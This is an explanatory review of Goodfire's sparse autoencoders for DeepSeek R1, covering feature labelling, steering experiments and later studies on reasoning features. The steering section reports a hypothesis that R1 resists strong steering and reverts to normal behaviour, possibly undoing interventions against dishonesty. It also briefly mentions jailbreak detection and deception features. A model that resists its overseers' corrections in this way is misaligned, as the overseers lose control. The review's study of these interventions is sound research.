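# Goodfire's sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1: what they found inside a reasoning model, and what later work made of it

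## Before April 2025: reasoning models, sparse autoencoders and Goodfire's first releases

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length in writing before it gives its answer. In April 2025 Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the insides of neural networks, released two sparse autoencoders for R1. These are small networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces a person can try to name. The accompanying post, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, describes them as the first public ones for a true reasoning model. They matter because nobody can tell from R1's written reasoning alone what computation produced it.

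### DeepSeek R1 and its thinking traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Its MIT licence lets anyone download, run and alter the model's weights (DeepSeek, 2025). This kind of research needs open weights because it uses a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one).

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design is a mixture of experts, in which a layer holds many parallel sub-networks and a router sends each token through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, reports 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. All 671 billion must still be held in memory, so few independent researchers can run the model.

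Reinforcement learning turned this base into a reasoning model. In such training a model produces answers, some rule scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek first tried it with nothing else, on a model it named R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and fixed rules gave each a reward $r_i$ for a correct result and for putting the working between the right tags. The update weighted each answer by its advantage over the rest of its group:

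$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0, the four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the twelve about −0.6. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Even so, the thinking traces (the text before the final answer) grew steadily longer, and R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

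Among the habits that appeared was backtracking, the dropping of one line of reasoning to try another. Here is an invented trace for the question of how many two-digit numbers divide evenly by both 4 and 6:

> A number that divides by 4 and by 6 must divide by 24. That gives 24, 48, 72 and 96, so there are four numbers. Wait, 12 divides by both and isn't a multiple of 24. The least common multiple is 12, so the list is 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 84 and 96, which makes eight numbers.

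DeepSeek tracked reflective habits by counting words from a list that included "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and jumped after step 8,000. Word counts are a loose measure of backtracking, though, because these words can also introduce a check that changes nothing. One worked example in *DeepSeek-R1* contains the sentence "Wait, that seems too simplified", but the text that follows confirms the earlier steps and keeps the result.

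R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of conversational examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The next stage was fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts) on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces that DeepSeek had generated with the model from the previous stage and filtered for correct answers. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

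People therefore helped shape how R1's traces sound. For the non-reasoning samples, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers the user's situation. Two of the examples it published, one on code and one on a poem, open with "Okay, I need to". Stock openings like this later turned out to matter for steering R1.

Alongside the full model, DeepSeek released six distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes them as standard dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, and notes that DeepSeek ran no reinforcement learning on them directly. DeepSeek reported that they outperformed small models it had tried to train with reinforcement learning from the start. Their size makes them convenient stand-ins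 for R1. But they share R1's way of writing, not its layers or weights, so a structure found inside one may not exist in R1.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a model seldom represents a single concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, builds on a common hypothesis about why. It holds that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and can have more of these directions than dimensions because they are almost at right angles. If this is right, each concept is spread across many neurons, and the task is to recover the directions.

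A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, attempts this by learning to rebuild activations from a large dictionary while using only a few entries at a time. The activation $x$ usually comes from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

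Each entry of $h$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus an offset, and $\sigma$ sets negative results to zero. After training, only a few entries of $h$ are non-zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and a feature is one such direction together with its entry in $h$. When three entries are non-zero, the rebuilt activation is $b_{dec}$ plus three directions, each scaled by its entry.

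Training has to reward both accuracy and sparseness. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the write-up of its first SAE, uses the standard loss:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features by adding up the sizes of the entries in $h$, weighted by $\beta$. This penalty also shrinks entries that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest entries of $h$ and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance and leaves reconstruction error as the main quantity to minimise. On GPT-2 small, TopK gave better reconstructions than the standard design at the same sparsity.

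The same team, at OpenAI, trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but it missed some of the information the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

This training does not label the features. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. Goodfire automated this for its Llama SAE by giving Anthropic's model Claude examples that ranged from weak to strong activation and asking what they had in common. Goodfire then tested whether a model could use the label to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not.

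Labels of this kind can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would still score well under an earlier method. Goodfire found its own pipeline weakest on features that fire on punctuation and special formatting tokens, because Claude tended to label the token and miss what the feature stored about the token's context. These features were often the most influential. A label based on the passages that activate a feature also describes only when the feature is active, not how it affects the output.

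### Steering, and Goodfire's work on Llama and Evo 2

Steering is the usual way to find out. Since the SAE rebuilds $x$ imperfectly, there is a leftover $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Goodfire changed one entry of $h$, decoded the result, and added the leftover back so that everything the SAE had failed to capture stayed as it was. Raising a feature's entry by $\alpha$ then amounts to

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

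where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The remaining layers carry on from $x'$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes against the feature.

Goodfire released this publicly in September 2024 as a desktop preview. Users could chat with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, see which features had contributed to a reply, and turn them up or down. Goodfire had trained the layer 19 SAE on a million real chatbot conversations after finding that features from web text transferred less well to chat. The company kept the older loss because TopK autoencoders seemed to produce some features that were active suspiciously often.

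Steering was already uneven on this small model. Some features changed the output reliably, while similar-looking ones did little. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing a behaviour often took several. Goodfire guessed that later layers might restore what an intervention had removed, but did not test this in the post.

In December 2024 the company moved to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* includes an example of steering strength, in which the model describes the Andromeda Galaxy while a feature for pirate speech is increased. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style shifted completely. At 0.6 most facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Claude, which graded the replies for coherence and pirate style,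 still gave high marks at 1.4, so an automatic grade measures only what the grader was told to look for. The example also shows the usual pattern when steering a non-reasoning model, in which more strength brings more of the behaviour and more damage elsewhere. Goodfire later reported that R1 departed from this pattern.

Goodfire also used the 70B autoencoder in Ember, a hosted programming interface it launched on 23 December 2024. Ember let developers read and change features in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B without running the models themselves. Its Auto Steer tool searched for features and strengths that suited a short written request. Developers could also have a program turn up the refusal feature when the model's features showed the pattern of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

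Goodfire then released the autoencoders openly. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, dated 10 January 2025, places them at layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger, with an average of 91 and 121 active features per token respectively. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how, a month later, the company worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, to train SAEs on layer 26 of Evo 2. This 40-billion-parameter DNA model was trained by its makers on more than 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch, so some positions can have more than others. By the spring, Goodfire had worked with a 70-billion-parameter chat model and a DNA model, but had published nothing on a model that reasons at length.

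### Sparse autoencoders in spring 2025

The case for SAEs relied heavily on Anthropic's work of May 2024. Earlier successes had come from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, or under one in 100,000 for the largest SAE, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others appeared to track deception, flattery and security holes in code.

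The team warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can know about lies without telling them. The work also had technical shortfalls. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers could show that a feature's strong activations matched its label, but had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature fired when the concept was present.

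In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a much less favourable assessment. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with some practical task outside interpretability. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples.

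The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new ones. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on chat closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and it too did worse on the new prompts. This suggests that the SAE had lost information that the model's activations contained.

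One result did favour SAEs. Their features quickly exposed accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar insights into flawed data with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but they still expected SAEs to help in exploring puzzling behaviour.

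How far this counts against an SAE for R1 depends on what the SAE is used for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for. In early 2025 nobody had a list of the concepts inside a large reasoning model, and an SAE can propose candidates without one. But the loss of information is a problem whether an SAE is used to find unknown concepts or detect known ones, and the failure of the single-feature classifier is a reason to doubt that one labelled feature captures a whole concept. When Goodfire released the R1 autoencoders the following month, it conceded that SAEs had "a number of known limitations" and would not solve interpretability as a whole, but said they remained a central tool for studying how models work.

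## The two autoencoders and their features, and later tests of "reasoning features"

### What Goodfire released

Dron Hazra, Daniel Balsam and seven colleagues wrote the post on R1. Goodfire published the autoencoders around 16 April 2025, according to Balsam's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It trained both on R1's activations at layer 37. For the general reasoning SAE, it used its own reasoning dataset, which it also published, with about 27,300 entries. For the math SAE, it used OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the "logic" SAE, apparently its name for the general one, and replaced it on 17 April. Results from a copy downloaded before then are therefore unreliable.

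Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* repository has the same MIT licence as R1. Its configuration file for the math SAE gives an input width of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4 and k = 128. The expansion factor is the ratio of features to input width, so the dictionary has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 features. The file does not define k. If k has the same meaning as in TopK, a variant of which Goodfire had used for Evo 2, then 128 features, or about 0.45% of the dictionary, are active for each token. The encoder and decoder each have 7,168 × 28,672 weights, for a total of about 411 million.

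This is a small dictionary for such a large model. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, and even the SAE for an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 has 65,536. A smaller dictionary describes the model's activity in broader terms, and rarer concepts may have no feature of their own. The general SAE has at least 24,000 features, since Goodfire's examples from it include number 24186.

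An SAE of this size runs on an ordinary computer, but getting its input takes much more computing power, because the activations come from running R1 up to layer 37. For people who cannot do this, Goodfire published databases that list the passages on which each feature was most active. Anyone can use these to propose a label for a feature, but checking the label against a new passage, or steering with the feature, still requires running R1.

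Goodfire wrote that the SAEs had learned many features for behaviours central to reasoning models, such as backtracking. The post shows five examples from the general SAE (features 15204, 24186, 18911, 17462 and 12281). Goodfire called them "curated", meaning hand-picked, so they cannot show how common such features are. The post also has an interactive map of the general SAE's features, made with UMAP, a method that lays out long vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones land near each other.

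The post does not report how accurately either SAE rebuilds R1's activations, what share of the features a person could interpret, or how many relate to reasoning. The missing accuracy figure is a serious gap, because even OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 missed some of what the model used.

### How far the claim to be first holds

Goodfire claimed that its SAEs were the first for "a true reasoning model" and the first at their scale. The claim about scale looks sound, and Goodfire's own previous SAEs for language models had stopped at 70 billion parameters. The other claim depends on whether distilled R1 models count as true reasoning models, because SAEs for those already existed. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* lists Llama Scope R1, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in February 2025 for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That team had also used OpenR1-Math,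 according to Neuronpedia. In March 2025 a Moscow group posted a study of the same distilled model using its own SAE, later published as Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*.

Goodfire was therefore first only if a distilled model is not a true reasoning model. One reason to exclude distilled models is that they went through no reinforcement learning of their own. But they write long thinking traces and backtrack in them, and Galichin and colleagues treat theirs as a reasoning model without qualification. Goodfire's narrower claim, that these were the first SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter R1, doesn't depend on how distilled models are classified.

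### Steering with reasoning features

Suppose the passages that most activate a feature all resemble "Wait, 12 works too, so the rule about 24 is wrong." The feature may track the discovery of a mistake or just the word "Wait", and a reader cannot tell which from those passages alone. Researchers could find out by rewording the line as "The list leaves out 12, so the rule about 24 is wrong" to see whether the feature stays active, and by putting "Wait" into a bread recipe to see whether the feature responds.

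None of the later studies described here tested Goodfire's R1 features in this way. They used smaller models, most often the distilled Llama, so their results apply to R1 only by analogy.

Galichin and colleagues deliberately started from vocabulary. They compared R1's thinking traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that are much more common in the traces and suggest doubt, reflection or a change of approach. Then they trained an SAE on layer 19 of the distilled Llama. It accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations with an average of 85 active features. They scored each feature $i$ by how much of its activity falls near the ten words:

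$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's average activation in a short window around the words, from two tokens before to three after, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sums turns these averages into shares of all feature activity. The factor $H_i$ is 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten words and falls towards 0 for one that responds to a single word. The exponent $\alpha$, set at 0.7, controls how much weight $H_i$ has.

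The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 in turn, at twice the feature's highest recorded activation. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points. They tested the nine best further, along with one that shortened the traces. Steering with feature 61104 raised the score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, by majority vote over four attempts. Feature 4395 gave the best result on MATH-500, a rise from 93.2% to 95.4%.

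These gains are uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to four more correct answers, and it is the best result from ten features. On MATH-500, the researchers measured the gain on the same benchmark they had used to pick the nine features, so part of it may be luck. Longer thinking does not explain the AIME result, since the traces with feature 61104 were slightly shorter than without steering. Feature 16778 lengthened them by 13.7% but brought only one more correct answer. Still, the features clearly affect the model's reasoning.

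In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected to choosing features by their activity, since a feature can be active near "wait" without causing anything. For each feature in an SAE at the model's last layer, they calculated which tokens its direction makes more likely, and kept the feature if the ten most strongly boosted tokens included at least two keywords for a reasoning strategy such as backtracking. This left 143 of 65,536 features in the distilled Llama and 357 in Qwen3-8B. They then steered with each remaining feature on 50 sample responses and kept the most effective one for each strategy. In the distilled Llama, 61% of the features that passed the keyword filter could control a strategy, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen by ReasonScore.

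They then compared the chosen features with three other ways of controlling the model: raising the scores of the keywords directly, inserting a written instruction into the trace, and adding a steering vector computed from labelled examples. Three other language models judged whether each method had made the strategy more evident than in the unsteered text. For backtracking, the success rates were:

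| Method | Distilled Llama, AIME | Distilled Llama, science questions | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword boosting | 30% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
| Inserted instruction | 21% | 35% | 12% | 17% |
| Steering vector | 67% | 61% | 55% | 80% |
| SAE feature | 69% | 78% | 78% | 81% |

At best, keyword boosting worked half as often as the SAE feature. In one published example, about checking an answer by a different method, boosting made the model write "another" but keep trying values as before, while the SAE feature made it look for a new approach. Fang and colleagues conclude that their features encode strategies and not only keywords.

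The position of the SAEs makes this less certain. At the last layer, almost no computation is left before the model picks its next word, so an added direction must work mainly by shifting the scores of many words at once. Because the chosen words become input for the rest of the response, this shift could change the model's strategy even if the feature doesn't represent a strategy. The objection is weaker for the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where the team found that features from beyond layer 20 also gave strong control.

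This kind of control can help a model correct its mistakes. When the distilled Llama answered a MATH-500 problem wrongly, the researchers added "wait" and let it keep thinking. It corrected 21% of these errors without steering and 33% with it. On AIME 2025, the rates were 1% and 6%.

### Token injection and paraphrase

The most direct evidence against reasoning features comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, who ran both of the tests that the "Wait" example calls for. They began as many earlier studies had, by looking for features that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text. Their measure was Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

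$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The 100 features with the highest $d$ became candidates. For each candidate, the team found the tokens that activate it most and inserted a few of them into the web text, either at the front, scattered throughout, or in place of other words. Some versions used short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond to these insertions, because the text still contains no reasoning.

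Ma and colleagues ran this test on 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded in each. For the distilled Llama, they used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, and 77 of 100 candidates responded when the reasoning text was mathematical and 59 when it was general. Ma and colleagues chose their own candidates from that SAE, so this is not a direct test of the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had verified by hand.

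The count is generous because it includes any significant shift of at least 0.2 standard deviations and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. If only shifts of at least 0.8 standard deviations count, the figures for the distilled Llama fall to 46 and 25. Those are still large shares, given that the intervention only adds a few words to unrelated text.

A harder test followed for the features that did not respond. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote non-reasoning passages meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning passages meant not to. It had up to ten rounds to produce three passages of each kind that worked. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openers such as "Let's break down" or on the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

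A feature that followed reasoning most of the time would probably also fail this test, because a persistent and capable adversary needs to find only a few exceptions. The count of zero is therefore best read as a finding that no single tested feature tracks reasoning without exception. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may mix a verbal cue with something deeper.

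They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour cues. In their simplified model, an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as a direction for "wait", plus variation spread evenly over $D$ other directions. The variation stands for the many ways of wording and arranging a piece of reasoning. A TopK SAE can keep the cue at the cost of one feature. Of the variation, $K$ active features capture on average at most this fraction:

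$$\frac{K}{D}\,\bigl(2\ln(2D) + 2\bigr)$$

With $K = 128$, as in Goodfire's math SAE, the limit is about 38% if the variation fills R1's entire 7,168-dimensional activation space. If the variation covers fewer than about 2,400 directions, the limit exceeds 100% and is no constraint. The model behind this limit also ignores that a real dictionary can give features to common combinations of directions. So the argument shows how an SAE could end up with a feature for "wait" and none for backtracking, but it doesn't show that Goodfire's did.

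These results are compatible with successful steering. A model that has learned what usually follows "wait" will tend to re-examine its work after writing the word, so a feature that only promotes the word can still produce backtracking. Ma and colleagues make this point and therefore give little weight to steering as evidence. Steering did not help in their own small trial on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Three features left the AIME score unchanged or lower, and one cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

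Goodfire's curated features have not been through the token-insertion test that Ma and colleagues ran on their candidate features. A tester could choose the tokens from passages already in the R1 databases, but would have to run R1 to see how the features respond.

### Where backtracking comes from

If a feature for "wait" reflects only the visible result of backtracking, something earlier in the model must prompt the word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for it without an SAE. They took thinking traces from the distilled Llama and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was built from. At layer 10, they averaged the base model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the full traces.

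Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction does little to raise the scores of "wait" or "but" directly, so it does not simply encode those words. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something, not yet identified, that reasoning training turned into a trigger for backtracking. The direction cannot be the whole trigger, because it is present in much of the text and does not reliably predict when the model will backtrack. Adding random noise also raised the rate of "wait", though by much less.

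This appears to conflict with a finding by Galichin and colleagues. They trained an SAE on the base model and ordinary text, then continued training it after switching to the distilled model, reasoning text, or both. None of their 46 features had a close match in the base model's SAE. After the switch to reasoning text alone, 4% did, and after both changes, 51% to 60% did, depending on which change came first. They concluded that the features emerge only with reasoning training. But an SAE learns features for directions that help reconstruct the activations it is trained on, so a direction can exist in a model without a matching SAE feature. The two studies also examined different layers. Training may have kept an early signal at layer 10 and built new features on it by layer 19, though neither study tested this.

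*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) isolates what such training adds. A transcoder adapter is a set of sparse features that learns how fine-tuning changed the computation in the blocks of neurons within each layer of a model. The researchers trained adapters on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled R1 counterpart. Of about 229,000 adapter features, 8.6% related to reasoning behaviour and 2.4% to hesitation, as in words such as "wait" and "hmm". Removing the hesitation features halved the length of the responses and barely reduced accuracy except on the hardest problems, such as those of AIME 2025. Suppressing them in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. On easier problems, much of this model's hesitation seems to contribute little to the answer, so a feature that tracks it would be little help in explaining how the model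 reached its result.

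## Steering R1: the delayed start, the return to normal behaviour, and later evidence on resistance

When steering R1 with its new features, Goodfire saw two effects it had not seen in non-reasoning models. Steering from the first token of the thinking trace failed, and steering too strongly brought back R1's normal behaviour. Goodfire described both as initial insights and had not yet systematically studied how often or why they occur. Its post gives one worked example of each.

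### The delayed start

Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's response, which for R1 is the first token of the thinking trace. Steering affected R1 only if Goodfire waited until the model had written its response prefix, a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

In the worked example, the prompt was "What is 1024 times 2?" and the feature was number 22286, labelled "Division". The aim was to make R1 divide instead of multiply, giving 512 rather than 2,048. On a scale of steering strengths from 0 to 10, this worked at 5, 6 and 7.

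Goodfire hypothesises that R1 treats the prefix as part of the prompt. More than 95% of R1's English thinking traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire supposes that such openings were just as common in the traces R1 learned from. This is plausible because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on traces from an earlier version of the model. Goodfire also saw the mix of active features change sharply between the prompt (including the prefix), the rest of the trace and the final answer.

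The other evidence is the position of attention sinks. In a model's attention layers, each token draws information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. A sink is a token that receives a very large share of this weight while carrying little information, and it is usually the first token of the input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models this first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights. Goodfire usually sees sinks at the very beginning of a model's response, but in R1 it saw them towards the end of the prefix. It took this as a sign that R1's "true response" starts only there.

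However, Goodfire defines a sink as a token whose average activation strength is far above normal, which does not measure attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, distinguish attention sinks from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a token's vector. The two usually fall on the same tokens, but when Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how a model normalises its activations, the attention sinks remained. Goodfire's observation therefore shows where R1's activations are unusually strong but only suggests where its attention goes.

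Unusually strong activations matter in R1. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced its massive activations to 10 of its 15,677 experts. When they made R1 skip those ten, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 79% to zero, while skipping ten random experts barely changed it. But a strong activation late in the prefix does not necessarily mark a boundary. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports sinks on commas, full stops and function words such as "the" and "of", as well as on the first token. R1's stock opening contains several such tokens.

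Steering the prompt works in other models, so even if R1 does treat the prefix as part of the prompt, that would not explain why steering the prefix fails. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, added a direction to every token of the prompt in eleven models and generally got more of the intended concept. R1 might instead be so certain of its opening words that the added direction cannot change them. That would explain an unchanged prefix. But if Goodfire kept steering after the prefix, the rest of the trace was steered in the same way as in the successful runs, and it should have changed too. Steering the prefix would then have to disturb something that later tokens rely on. Knowing whether the failed runs gave normal or damaged answers would help, but the post describes them only as failures.

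A researcher could test Goodfire's hypothesis by making R1 start its trace without the stock phrase. If that phrase is the obstacle, steering should work from the first token. If steering still needs a delay of about ten tokens, position in the trace is the more likely cause.

In non-reasoning models, early steering can work very well. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, got Google's Gemma 2 models to solve mathematics problems step by step with a strength that starts high and fades quickly:

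$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens written so far, and $\omega$ and $k$ set how fast the steering fades. The strength began at 400 or 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so nearly all the steering happened in the opening tokens, where steering fails in R1. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where steering with a single reasoning feature lost most of its effect if it began after the first step. The first few words largely determined whether these models answered at once or reasoned first, but R1 reasons in any case, so its first words determine much less.

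The delay does not seem to be a general property of reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, called a software tool. They averaged the activations just before the first reasoning token in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average for the other cases. Adding this difference to the activations throughout the prompt and response made Qwen3-4B call a tool in up to 62% of the cases where it otherwise would not have. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. This method steers the prompt as well as the response, while Goodfire's starts with the response, so it is not a direct test of Goodfire's method.

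### The return to normal behaviour

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour until the text becomes incoherent, as with the pirate speech in Llama 3.3 70B. Xie saw this incoherence in Gemma 2, where constant steering often ended in a single repeated word. For some of R1's features, Goodfire found that increasing the strength first produced the steered behaviour, then returned R1 to its normal behaviour, and only then made it incoherent.

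The worked example uses the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and feature 15072, labelled "Answer Quickly", which should shorten R1's thinking. Steering again succeeded at strengths 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. At 8 or above, it could have failed because R1 returned to normal thinking or because it became incoherent, so the range of successful strengths alone doesn't show that R1 returned to normal. The evidence for that is Goodfire's description of R1's outputs.

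Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations have become confused, then stops and corrects course. Goodfire suggested that reasoning training might reward this kind of "awareness" of internal state, because reasoning models often backtrack when an approach isn't working. If the effect is general, it could be a problem for safety, because steering a model more strongly away from dishonest answers might bring the dishonesty back. Goodfire concluded that changing the behaviour of such models may take more sophisticated techniques.

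Goodfire reports no runs that steer with a random direction of the same size, so the return to normal behaviour may have nothing to do with the particular feature. It also reports no matching runs on DeepSeek-V3, which has R1's architecture but not its reasoning training. Without those runs, the difference between R1 and the non-reasoning models could be due to R1's size or its mixture-of-experts design. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on backtracking by steering both the distilled Llama and its base model.

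### Explanations without self-monitoring

A steered behaviour can also fade at high strength for purely mathematical reasons. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, steering changes the probability of each possible next token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_w p_0(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}}$$

where $M(z)$ is high if the token is much more likely in text about the target concept than in other text. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with $\alpha$, so most tokens gain at first and then lose to the few with the highest $M$.

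Suppose a model chooses among three words with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2, and their probabilities without steering are 90%, 9% and 1%. At a steering strength of 2, the probabilities become 43%, 32% and 26%. At a strength of 5, they become 0.4%, 6% and 94%. The middle word's probability rises and then falls, even though the calculation includes no step that detects errors.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for most concept-related words in the eleven real models. This could explain why a behaviour that depends on particular words appears only within a band of strengths. But it doesn't explain why R1's original behaviour comes back. In the example, the word most likely at the start keeps losing probability. The analysis shows that in a real model, the output at extreme strength stops depending on the prompt, so it could not be a normal answer to the question.

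Goodfire's researchers later proposed another mechanism, in a paper that shares an author, Owen Lewis, with the R1 post. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, suggest that a model's layers pull disturbed activations back towards normal ones automatically. To look for this, they rotated an activation $x$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a chosen direction $u$ while keeping its length fixed:

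$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

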